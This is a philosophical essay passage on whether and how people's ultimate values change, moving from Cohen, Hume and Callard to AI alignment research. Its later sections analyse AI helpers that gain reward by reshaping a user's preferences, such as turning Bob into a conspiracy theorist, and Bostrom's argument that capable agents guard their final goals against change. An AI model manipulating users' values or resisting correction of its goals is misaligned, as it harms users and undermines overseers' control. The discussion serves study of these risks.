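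- If a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
- The explanation relies on a more ultimate principle, which someone could go on holding even if she came to deny the fact.
- The series of explanations can't go on for ever.

Cohen concludes that any principle that rests on a fact also rests, in the end, on a principle that depends on no facts.

Suppose the voter says that the valley should have steady electric power because the clinics need it to open at night. This fact supports her principle only because she also thinks that people should be able to see a doctor at night. She would still think so if the clinics could run on oil lamps. Asked why people should be able to see a doctor at night, she cites another fact, that some patients would otherwise die before morning, and another principle, that people should not be left to die when others can save them. She would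 hold this principle even if nobody ever fell ill at night. If she can't name a further fact that it depends on, the chain of reasons has ended. She still needs facts to work out what the principle requires of the valley.

Much of the criticism concerns the premise that the series must end. *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) reports that Cohen gave several reasons for this premise in a later book. He found it implausible that someone could go on giving credible answers indefinitely, and he thought few people would believe that there are infinitely many principles to cite. He also thought that someone whose reasons never ended would not clearly grasp what her principles are and why she holds them.

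These reasons count against an endless series but not obviously against a circle. The voter might value health partly because healthy people can enjoy the river, and the river partly because it keeps people healthy. Many philosophers regard circular justification as a fallacy, but others think that beliefs and values can support one another. Cohen's remark about a clear grasp also limits the argument in practice, because many people have only a vague idea of why they hold their principles.

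Ypi (2012) thinks the argument leads to a regress like the "Third Man", an old objection to Plato's theory of Forms. If large things are large because of a Form of Largeness, and that Form is itself large, then another Form has to explain why the first Form and the things are all large, and so on forever. Similarly, if a fact can support a principle only with the help of a second principle, one can ask why the fact and the second principle together support the first. If the answer always has to be another principle, the series never ends. A defender of Cohen could answer that the fact and the second principle logically imply the first, so no further principle is needed to explain the support.

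Kofman (2012) makes a more damaging point in *How Insensitive*. Whenever a fact F supports a principle P, one can write down "If F, then P". For instance, "If the clinics need steady power, the valley should have it" holds whether or not the clinics need it. In that sense it depends on no facts, but it is trivial and explains nothing. Kofman also argues that principles that look ultimate have hidden qualifications tied to circumstances. Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, separates the facts a principle mentions from the facts on which its correctness depends. The conditional about the clinics mentions a fact without depending on it. Ammann had a similar complaint about fixed values, that one will always find a top of the hierarchy if anything may count as the top.

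Even if Cohen is right about how principles support one another, nobody's mind has to be organised that way. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, distinguish the logical structure of principles from their justification, and how someone came to hold her principles is a third matter. On Cohen's view, a general principle about saving lives comes first in the voter's justification, but she may be surer that children should have clinics than of any such principle. She may have learned to care about clinics from her mother, a nurse, and thought of the general principle only when a neighbour asked for one. If the neighbour then refuted it, she would look for a better one and go on supporting the clinics.

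The order can also differ between people with the same principles. Two believers may both think that they should do good and obey God, but one may obey God because he thinks God commands what is good, while the other may do good because God commands it.

Cohen's conclusion doesn't support the view that tastes or criteria are fixed. Even if everyone always has some principle that depends on no facts, a person may hold different ones at twenty and at fifty. But if he is right, no new fact could be a reason to give up such a principle, because it never depended on facts.

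New facts could still cause someone to stop valuing a thing for its own sake. Suppose the voter, who has come to value the wild river this way, learns that her brother has drowned in it and no longer cares what happens to it. The news changed what she values, but it isn't evidence that a wild river is worth less than she thought.

### Would the old preference come back?

Cohen's idea of a principle that someone would keep even if she denied a fact suggests a practical test. When a preference has changed along with a belief, one can ask whether restoring the old belief would restore the old preference. The voter who switched to the solar farm would go back to the dam if she learned that the samples in the survey of the valley's water had been mixed up, so her criterion had not changed. The test resembles offering her choices at stated odds, except that it changes her beliefs instead of asking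 her to set them aside.

Ammann gives a harder example. Anna gives up meat after changing her mind about the moral standing of animals. Ammann classes this as replacing a value, but whether it is depends on why Anna changed her mind. If she has just learned that pigs feel pain much as dogs do, and would eat pork again if she learned that they don't, her criterion may always have been that people should not cause pain for the sake of a meal. If she has known since childhood that pigs feel pain, and it has only now begun to matter to her, she has no old belief about their pain to go back to.

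The test works only with factual beliefs. Anna would surely eat meat again if she went back to believing that animals don't matter, but that belief may just be her old value in different words.

The test can also give the wrong answer. After five years without meat, Anna may find the smell of it disgusting. She then wouldn't eat pork even if she learned that pigs feel nothing, but her disgust is not a new standard for ranking futures. The test can err in the other direction with the bereaved voter. If her brother turned up alive, she would probably love the river again. That would make it look as if she had wanted the river only as a means to her brother's safety, but she never did. The test alone does not show whether the belief would bring the preference back by giving her a reason for it, and that difference matters.

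Ammann also mentions a child who cares about animals and wants to be a vet, but who later comes to care about the arts and wants to be a violinist. Suppose she dropped her first plan when she heard that vets have to put animals down. At twenty, she would not return to it even if she learned that vets never do this. But by then she has practised the violin for ten years and has, in Stigler and Becker's terms, a great deal of violin capital. With the same ranking of lives that once led her to prefer veterinary school, she may now prefer the conservatory. To apply the test properly, we would also have to imagine her without those ten years of practice, and it is hard to say what she would want then.

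A man who loses his religious faith may stop keeping the Sabbath but go on giving to the poor. If his faith returned, he would probably keep the Sabbath again, which suggests that he kept it only because he thought God had commanded it. One of his criteria may have been, and may still be, to obey God if there is a God. His giving is harder to interpret. He may always have cared about the poor for their own sake, or he may have started giving out of obedience and come to care about them later, in which case a means has turned into an end. To tell which, one would need to know whether he would have kept giving if he had lost his faith years earlier.

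He may also have lost his faith because he came to find some of God's commands cruel. In that case his values changed first and his beliefs followed. It is unclear whether he could regain his old belief while keeping his new values.

### Could the change have gone another way?

Ammann instead identifies genuine change by whether the person could, "in the relevant sense", have taken another path. Clara, for example, might have refined her idea of honesty by asking whether white lies are acceptable, and never have thought about misleading people with true statements. Ammann allows that someone might reasonably describe a completely inevitable change as the unfolding of a value that was already latent.

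Ammann applies this to a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or she may conclude that only a state with a monopoly of force can keep the peace. Insisting that one of these views was already latent in her would not help anyone predict which she will adopt. Her experiences may decide that, rather than her early hatred of violence. Ammann concludes that a child who could adopt either set of values must change her values in doing so.

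The fact that a child could become either a pacifist or a defender of the state does not show that her ultimate criterion could change, because both may want as little violence as possible and disagree about how to achieve it. She could reach either view simply by learning different things. But if two children hate violence equally, have the same evidence and reason equally well, and still rank complete futures differently, their information can't explain the difference. Their choices alone would not show that their rankings differ, because a child who thinks the violin and the cello equally good could take up either.

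Suppose two people read the same book about slaughterhouses and believe every word, but only one of them gives up meat. Something other than information must explain the difference. But perhaps the one who gave it up had always cared more about animals, and the book told her what was happening to them. The comparison shows that their criteria differ now. It shows that one person's criterion changed only if both started with the same one, and that is as hard to find out as whether a person has a new criterion or only new information.

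Inevitable changes are also a problem for the mark. At puberty, nearly everyone comes to want things they did not want as children, whatever their upbringing. Some of these new wants may affect how they rank whole lives, even without new information. Ammann could call this the unfolding of a latent value, since she wants to know whether values are malleable. Whether the change was avoidable matters less to someone who wants to know whether a criterion has changed.

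Holding the facts fixed is also difficult. Ammann cites the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, who write about transformative experiences and people who aspire to new values. A new parent has probably learned things about parenthood that she couldn't have learned from a book, so it is hard to say what she would value with the same information and no child.

### Hanson and Callard on revising one's own values

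Callard and the economist Robin Hanson discussed changes of value in *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Hanson starts by observing that people fill their heads quickly and carelessly with whatever they pick up from parents and films. He concludes that they should be ready to revise their values as well as their beliefs. They can check their beliefs against evidence, and can at least check whether their values are consistent from one choice to the next.

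Callard replies that anyone who criticises one value relies on another, which he isn't questioning at the time. Even someone who makes his values more consistent relies on the value he places on consistency. Callard loves buying dresses, for example, but she also wants space in her bedroom, and seeing that the two conflict doesn't tell her which should give way. Hanson answers that buying a lot of dresses is a strategy, not a value. A defender of fixed values would say much the same about the yellow box.

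Hanson accepts that people have to hold some values constant while they examine others. He says the same is true of beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that beliefs can't change. This weakens the case for a fixed ultimate criterion. Every revision may need some value to be held constant, but it can be a different value each time. A person could rely on kindness when she reconsiders her ambition, and years later rely on something else when she reconsiders kindness. She might eventually replace every value she started with.

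Callard doubts that checks for consistency can take anyone that far. She thinks people who adjust their values this way soon reach what they care about most and refuse to change it. She thinks they deliberately make deeper changes by coming to appreciate more fully something whose worth they only dimly grasp, and other things then matter less to them. Hanson sees this as just a change of weights, with some values counting for more and others for less.

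Callard's view of valuing also makes it harder to separate new information from new criteria. She says that to value something is to be disposed to believe that it is valuable, to want it, and to have feelings about it, such as a sense of loss when it is gone. She believes that square dancing is valuable but doesn't value it herself, because she has no wish to do it. Only the belief can be true or false, so it is the only part that a person can, strictly speaking, doubt. If she is right, a person who loses a value may also lose a belief, and there may be no simple answer to whether their beliefs or their values changed.

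Hanson and Callard also disagree about Hanson's own life. He used to pursue the usual marks of status. Then he met people who had them, and they seemed to get less out of their status than he had hoped for. Other kinds of success came to attract him more. He sees this as a change in his values, but Callard thinks he still cares a lot about status and now wants it only for things that are actually good. His disappointment sounds like new information about what status brings, which would make status a means. But that explains only why status lost its appeal, and he says the other things also came to attract him directly.

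Callard collected books at school, and at college she realised that what she liked was the ideas in them. Now she throws a book away after reading it and buys another copy if she needs it again. She insists that she had sincerely valued the physical books. The belief test helps little here, because she doesn't seem to have learned any fact about books that one could take back.

Hanson has also become much less libertarian in recent years. After learning about cultural evolution, he came to think that the cultures that did well in the past were not very libertarian, and he now cares more about whether a culture is adaptive. Callard asks whether he had always valued adaptiveness so highly. He says he had assumed it went together with the other things he valued, so he never had to rank them. If he became convinced that libertarian cultures do well after all, he might well become a libertarian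 again, which would mean, by the belief test, that only his information has changed. But if he had never ranked liberty against adaptiveness, he had no settled criterion to apply when he learned that they conflict, and he might have put liberty first given the same information.

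## Rules for revising one's own values

Hanson may never have ranked liberty against adaptiveness, but he has views about how people should revise their values. Perhaps these rules stay fixed while everything else a person values changes. Tamsin Leake, an AI safety researcher, suggests something similar in a comment on Ammann's essays. Leake says that our "axiomatic" values are the ones we don't want to change or lose, and that what Ammann calls value change is only change in instrumental values. Leake agrees that our preferences about how to organise society should change over time, but concludes that they aren't terminal, and that our terminal values on the subject are "meta-values" about how the other values should change.

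Leake concedes that real people aren't coherent enough to have immutable terminal values. Their values drift, and they often can't tell which ones are terminal. The claim is therefore mainly that people should work out what their axiomatic values are and then keep them, so examples of people whose deepest values have drifted don't refute it.

But not wanting a value to change is a poor test of whether it is ultimate. *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a dialogue about whether changing one's own values can be rational, describes how two agents with conflicting preferences may each agree to become a little more like the other, because both would lose more by fighting. If a voter who ranks futures by healthy lives makes such a deal with someone who values wild rivers, she wants her ultimate criterion to change because she expects the deal to serve healthy lives better than fighting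 would.

### Standards for futures and standards for revision

A substantive criterion, such as "healthy lives are what matters", ranks futures directly. A procedural one, such as "I revise my values only by informed reflection", restricts how a person may come to rank them. People who share a procedural criterion can still want opposite things.

Suppose two sisters in the valley both start out ranking futures by healthy lives. They also agree to change their values only after a year spent close to what is at stake, and only if the change survives an argument with someone who disagrees. One sister spends her year working at a clinic, while the other counts birds along the river. Afterwards they still agree about what the dam and the solar farm would lead to, and neither has broken the rule. But the first sister backs the dam, while the second backs the solar farm because she has come to value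 the wild river for its own sake, as the voter did after her summer of walks.

A stricter rule might make each sister spend a year in both places. They might still disagree, because someone who already loves the river may see the clinic differently from someone who doesn't.

It is also unclear whether the rule is more ultimate than the values it lets in. The first sister doesn't want people to be healthy as a means to having reflected properly. Leake's view fits her better if her criterion is "whatever I would value after informed reflection", since her concern for health is then only her best guess at what she would value. One could test this by asking what she would do if a reliable friend told her that a year of reflection would leave her indifferent to other people's health. If the rule is ultimate for her, she should take this as evidence that she has been wrong about health, much as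 the voter took the survey as evidence about mosquitoes. If she refuses to reflect, as the man fighting alcoholism refuses to enter the bar, she cares about health more than about the rule. I suspect most people would do some of both.

Even if both sisters put the rule first, they may have different criteria. "Whatever I would value" refers to different things depending on who says it, as "my mother" does. Two children who each want their own mother to win a race want different people to win.

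### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "second-order desires" for desires about one's own desires. In his best-known example, an addict craves a drug but hates the craving and wants his wish to stay clean to prevail. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "meta-preferences" for preferences about preferences. One example in the paper is a person with racist instincts who would rather not have them.

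Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences from "preference-change preferences", which concern how a preference comes about. The voter may love the river but have a meta-preference to love it less, because her love makes her neglect the clinics. If she would still refuse to let a hypnotist remove that love, she also has a preference-change preference. People can also want their preferences to be consistent with one another, which Franklin and colleagues suggest may itself be a third-order preference.

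They use meta-preferences to criticise the idea that serving someone's true interests means respecting idealised preferences of the kind Arneson defined. They argue that requirements such as full information and rational reflection are themselves meta-preferences. If someone feels that her true preferences emerge when she is emotional, Arneson's definition, which requires a calm mood, would misrepresent her by her own standards. For example, if the voter cares about the river only when she is standing beside it, someone has to decide whether to believe what she says there or what she says at her desk.

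This argument works better for mood than for information. Someone who wants penicillin for her sister because she thinks it cures pneumonia already has a reason to want to know whether it does, whatever her meta-preferences are. But her wish to save her sister gives her no similar reason to trust her judgment about what matters in life more when she is calm than when she is agitated.

Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. For example, a man who vaguely wishes he liked opera has little reason to give up the football he loves.

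### When the rule changes too

Rules for revising values can change as well. Suppose a young man changes his values only when the elders of his church agree. The elders admire independent minds, so they tell him to trust his own judgement from now on. Ten years later, his judgement has led him to values that appal them. Each change followed the rule he held at the time, but his original rule would never have allowed him to go straight from his first values to his last.

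One could say he still had a fixed rule, which was to change his rules only as his current rule allowed. That rule excludes some changes, such as those made under hypnosis, unless an earlier rule permits hypnosis. But he could follow it and end up with almost any set of values. Leake can therefore always find something that stayed constant in a life like his, but it may be of very little help in predicting which futures he will want.

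A change in values that breaks a person's old rule for revising them is a different problem, because the person may approve of the change afterwards. A man who once wanted to decide everything for himself might, after months of pressure from a guru, think that people should let gurus decide for them. He would then approve of what the guru did, even though it violated his former meta-preferences. Appealing to his preferences about his meta-preferences doesn't help if the guru has changed those too.

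### Legitimate change and value collapse

Ammann tries to judge changes of value by the process that produced them, not by whether the new values are better. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how institutions gain and use power. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological coercion on its members. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same value, so if only Elsa's change is objectionable, the objection can't be to loving jazz.

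Ammann suggests that the difference is how far the person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. Her third case is less clear. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed within weeks. Nobody coerces Finley, but the system serves the company's interests and may exploit compulsive habits.

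This criterion has drawbacks, and Ammann accepts some of them. It would generally forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, even though many people would welcome the result. It is also hard to apply to upbringing. A child can't halt her own education, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that thinkers since Aristotle have considered shaping children's desires part of moral education. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and says she wants to test it on parenting and education.

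She also thinks it is wrong to obstruct legitimate change. One reason comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should therefore protect their ability to change their minds. She worries particularly about what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, which happens when people state their values too explicitly.

People notice what they value, and once they adopt an explicit measure, they pay more attention to what it captures and less to everything else. A university that measures learning by grades may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. People who no longer look for these things don't discover that the measure leaves them out, so they don't correct it. Ammann doesn't claim that this always happens, and she grants that grades make it easy to compare students across subjects.

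Leake's project of working out our axiomatic values and then never changing them risks value collapse. If the voter decides that "healthy lives" means life expectancy and commits to that definition, she may never notice that people in the valley are living longer but lonelier lives. A procedural rule leaves more room for such discoveries, but it can also collapse, as when a hospital that wants patients to make informed choices ends up counting signed consent forms.

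### Helping someone whose values may change

Anyone who helps another person over a long period has to decide which changes of mind to go along with. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues that AI systems in this position should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. For example, an AI assistant that recommends hobbies to a man based only on what he already values could keep him from discovering anything new to value.

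In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish informed preference change from "genuine" value change, which may result from drift, a decision to adopt a new way of life, or a transformation of the person. If people changed their preferences only by learning, a helper could aim at what the person would prefer if she were better informed. They think this is only a partial solution, because after a genuine change there is no sense in which the new preferences are more informed or rational than the old ones.

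The contrast is clear for the voter who reads the survey, but less clear for Daniel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that someone who practises an art form in order to appreciate it is changing their values voluntarily, whereas Callard might say that Daniel has come to see the worth of something he had only vaguely understood. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that people may change what they consider intrinsically valuable when they discover what they find pleasant, so both kinds of change can involve learning.

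Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, but it is hard to say how much weight each self should get, and the method ignores the fact that they are one person. They propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants or pretend that hard choices have an obvious answer. It lets a person's values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them. This is sensible advice, but someone still has to say which ways are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide this collectively.

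*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines mathematically what happens when the helper can influence the preferences it serves. In the usual model, a single reward function scores each step of the helper's behaviour, and the helper tries to maximise the total. In the paper's model, the person can be in several "cognitive states", each with its own reward function, and the helper's actions can move the person from one state to another.

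In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he stays or becomes his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob wants never to be shown them, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants always to be shown them, even if he stops being one, so no policy is best by both standards.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he is still his ordinary self, and each later one scores 100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does best by converting him. If it scores every step by his initial preferences instead, it will leave the ordinary Bob alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him that way and convert him again if he recovers by chance.

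An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can also change him for the worse by his later standards. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. If the assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate it, and the assistant will keep encouraging him anyway.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring the helper and find a problem with each:

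| Preferences that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The helper may gain by changing them, as with Bob |
| Those he has at the end | The helper can ignore his earlier objections entirely |
| Those he had at the start | They may become locked in, or the helper may push him into a life he will hate |
| Those he would have had without the helper | The helper can't improve on that course, and may still push Derek into poetry |
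| Those he has at each moment, if the helper leaves their natural course unchanged | The helper often can do nothing useful |
| Those he has now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait pays off immediately, though he trusts the helper less later |
| One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still move him away from it |
| All the sets he could come to have, none of which may rank the result below inaction | For Bob, only inaction qualifies |

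They also prove a theorem about the first of these, for a narrow class of cases. The person has two possible sets of preferences, the helper can change the first into the second, and the change is permanent and predictable. Suppose the person can be more satisfied on average after the change, judged by his new preferences, than he could ever be without it, judged by his old ones. Then a helper that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead, because the loss from making the change is limited and the gain continues indefinitely. If the change loses 100 points once and gains 1 point a step, the total gain exceeds the loss after more than 100 steps.

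The criticisms of the eight methods rest on examples, so they don't rule out a successful ninth method. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that there may be no straightforward solution. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

They also observe that the same mathematics can describe cases that people judge differently. For instance, we could replace Bob with a boy who never wants to practise the piano but would become a pianist who is grateful for every lesson. The scores could be identical, yet many people would want the helper to intervene. The cases differ in what the influence is and how it works, which the scores don't capture.

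Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model expresses wishes about influence only indirectly, and they suggest letting people's reward functions evaluate changes in their preferences. With such meta-preferences, Bob could object to the conversion itself. But once he was a conspiracy theorist he might approve of it, so the helper would still have to choose which Bob to listen to.

Researchers are still looking for ways to separate good changes from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which of a person's changing moral judgements an AI system should follow. The system may be right to ignore a change if the person has stopped considering all the information in front of her, but not if her later judgements are better formed than her earlier ones. This distinction helps with lapses of attention, but not with the case of the two sisters, who both reflected carefully.

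Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, not just try to satisfy them. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and that leave people more able to act. Endorsement alone isn't enough, because Bob could endorse either set of preferences once he had it.

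Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that asking people about their preferences helps form them. In a well-known experiment, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same. Questions about meta-preferences may have similar effects. The voter might give one answer if a helper asks whether she wants to stay true to her values, and another if it asks whether she wants to keep learning what matters.

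## The argument that greater capability leaves ultimate criteria unchanged

In the last example, Bob's values changed because an AI system showed him conspiracy theories. It is less clear what would happen to them if he only became cleverer, better informed or more powerful. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect a capable agent to keep the ultimate criteria it started with. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

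1. An agent chooses by the ultimate criteria it has at the time.
2. A capability gain improves the agent's predictions, its inferences and the means available to it.
3. None of these is itself an ultimate criterion.
4. An agent that foresees a change in its criteria will usually judge the change bad by its present ones, and will try to avoid it.
5. So an agent's criteria persist as it becomes more capable.

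Suppose the voter who ranks futures by healthy lives studies hydrology for ten years and becomes minister for water. She now knows far more about mosquitoes, reasons with fewer mistakes and can build dams instead of only voting for them. None of this gives her a reason to care about something other than health. If a hypnotist offers to make her care about wild rivers instead, she declines because she can foresee that fewer people would be healthy as a result.

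The conclusion goes further than the premises. Learning hydrology could cause her to acquire a new criterion, even though the two are not the same. After ten years of studying hydrology beside rivers, she may come to love them without anyone offering her a choice she could decline. At most, the argument covers changes that an agent foresees and can prevent.

### Hume on reason and passion

The premise that better predictions, inferences and means are not new criteria comes mainly from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Many earlier philosophers had taught that people are virtuous when they follow reason rather than their passions. Hume replied in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that the two can't conflict, because reason alone never moves anyone to act.

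Hume describes two kinds of reasoning. The first is abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, which concerns relations between ideas. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The second is reasoning about causes and effects, which people use to learn what will bring them pleasure or pain. But if someone cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one leads to the other won't move him. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and reason alone can't produce one. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

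Hume also argues that beliefs can be false because they represent the world, but a man's anger, like his thirst or his height, represents nothing and so can't contradict the truth. He allows that people can call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a mistake about whether something exists, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops longing for it once a friend convinces him that it isn't. Even then, Hume says, the mistake was in the judgment and not in the passion. Without such a mistake, it is not contrary to reason even for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

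The longing for the fruit is a concrete preference, and it disappears as promptly as the wish for the car keys did when the supermarket had no chocolate. But people also report that quiet reflection has changed what they want most. Hume answers that some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If the minister decides, after thinking at her desk, that the river matters more than the clinics, Hume can say that one calm passion has prevailed over another. This is hard to refute, for much the same reason that Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes are. If a calm passion feels just like reasoning, one can always attribute the change to a calm passion afterwards.

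Hume's view supports the premise much better than it supports the conclusion. He doesn't claim that passions are constant, and he says which passion prevails depends on a person's character and present mood. Even if reason can neither create nor destroy passions, other causes may. His claim that passions represent nothing is also open to dispute. If Callard is right that valuing something includes a disposition to believe that it is valuable, part of a value can be false, and reasoning could correct it.

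### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies similar ideas to artificial agents. He defends the "orthogonality thesis", which says that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. A final goal is what this discussion has called an ultimate criterion. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thinks such a system would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

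Bostrom admits some constraints. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

If Hume is right that beliefs cannot motivate an agent without a desire, the orthogonality thesis is safe from the objection that great intelligence would bring beliefs that motivate by themselves. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Its mind might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

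Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit about a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man might still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense and still be unable to fully understand them.

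This definition makes the premise automatically true. Whenever someone names an ability that might alter an agent's final goals, Bostrom can reply that it isn't part of intelligence. We then learn how he uses a word, but little about what happens when real people or machines become more capable. As a child grows up, she gets better at planning, but also at imagining how other people feel, remembering what she has regretted and noticing when her aims conflict. These abilities may develop together. Perhaps nobody can become very good at understanding people without also becoming more responsive to what matters to them, although successful con artists seem to be exceptions.

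Bostrom has a good reason for his definition. He wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system that plans superbly could transform the world whether or not philosophers would call it fully rational. His purpose requires only that such a system could exist. But the claim that criteria persist is about what happens to one agent over time, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle that. People of almost any age can have almost any amount of savings, but it doesn't follow that a person's savings stay the same as she gets older. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any goal one liked. The claim that criteria persist therefore also needs the premise about how an agent judges changes to its own criteria.

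### What it costs to replace a criterion

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's reason to keep its final goals. An agent that still has its present final goals in the future will be more likely to act in ways that achieve them, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. This applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent will routinely change its other goals as it learns.

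Suppose an agent can either keep its criterion or replace it, and we measure both outcomes by its present criterion. Keeping the criterion yields 100 units and replacing it yields 20. The agent loses 80 units by changing, so it refuses any compensation worth less than 80, is indifferent at exactly 80 and accepts anything higher.

For the minister, a unit might be one more healthy person in the valley. If she goes on caring about health, her work will keep 100 more people healthy. If the hypnotist makes her care about wild rivers instead, her work will still keep 20 more people healthy, because cleaner water improves health. A river society wants her to accept the hypnosis and offers to fund the clinics in return. If its money would keep another 50 people healthy, the total would be 70 instead of 100, so she refuses. If it would keep another 90 healthy, the total would be 110, so she accepts.

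The society has to pay her in something she values now. If it promised her a fortune after the hypnosis, she would expect her later self to spend it on the river, so the promise would be worth little to her. She also gives no weight to how pleased her later self would be, unless pleasure is part of her present criterion. And she has to care about the future. Someone who cares only about the next minute loses nothing by her present standard if the hypnotist changes what she will want tomorrow.

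On the same figures, the minister has a reason to take precautions. If a summer by the river has a one in ten chance of converting her, her expected loss is 0.1 × 80 = 8 units, and she should stay away unless the trip does more good than that. A capability gain can increase the loss. If she becomes ten times as effective at whatever she pursues, keeping her criterion yields 1,000 units and replacing it yields 200, so she would lose 800 by converting. In a case like this, a more capable agent has a stronger reason to guard its criterion.

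Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. Three of them work much like the river society's money:

- Other agents may be able to see its goals and refuse to make deals with it unless they trust it. It could then gain by adopting the keeping of its promises as a final goal and letting them check that it has done so.
- Others may have preferences about its goals, and it may want to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
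- Part of its utility function may cost more to store and process than it is worth, because the situations in which that part would matter hardly ever arise.

In the remaining case, an agent has a final goal about its own goals. For example, it might want to become an agent that acts out of compassion. This agent needs no outside incentive to change, because the change is good in itself by the agent's present criterion.

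Bostrom says that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are. But he thinks they sometimes willingly change the values themselves. Someone who decides to have a child may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, though at the time she may not particularly care about her future child or even like children. She may want to become a person who loves someone in that way, or she may want to be a parent and regard the change as part of it. In both cases her present criteria favour the change, as the premise about foreseen changes allows, yet they don't persist.

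Such exceptions may arise constantly for an agent that lives among others who can read its goals and bargain over them, but never for one that lives alone. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study what agents would tend to do if their intrinsic desires were random. He finds a bias towards keeping the desires they have, which agrees with Bostrom, but a bias across random desires doesn't show what any particular agent will do.

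### Whether changing one's values is irrational

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, so expected utility theory does not make all value change irrational. The minister breaks none of the conditions if she prefers the dam to the solar farm on Monday and, after a change of heart, prefers the solar farm on Tuesday.

Her change in preferences can still cost her money. If she pays $10 on Monday to exchange a solar farm contract for a dam contract, and $10 on Tuesday to exchange it back, she ends up with the original contract and $20 less. As in the standard argument against intransitive preferences, she has paid to return to where she began, but on each day she bought what she preferred. If she had foreseen Tuesday's change, she could have saved her first $10 or paid for a contract that she couldn't reverse. Expected utility theory therefore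 gives her a reason on Monday to prevent the change if she foresees it, but it doesn't follow that the change makes her irrational on Tuesday.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation relies on means-rationality. An agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the means that one of its goals requires. But an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has.

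This seems right about a minister who wakes up no longer caring about the clinics, since she has not made a mistake in planning. It is less convincing about a minister deciding whether to accept the hypnotist's offer. She still ranks futures by healthy lives while she decides, and she can predict that accepting without payment will lead to 20 units instead of 100. If it would be means-irrational for her to choose a water policy that keeps 20 people healthy over one that keeps 100 healthy, it is hard to see why choosing hypnosis with the same result would be different.

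Whether an agent resists a change also depends on how it evaluates what its later self will do. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows this with an agent that has to learn its values. The agent considers two views equally likely, that baking cakes is what matters and that causing deaths is what matters. Before choosing whether to bake one cake or cause three deaths, it can ask its programmers which view is correct.

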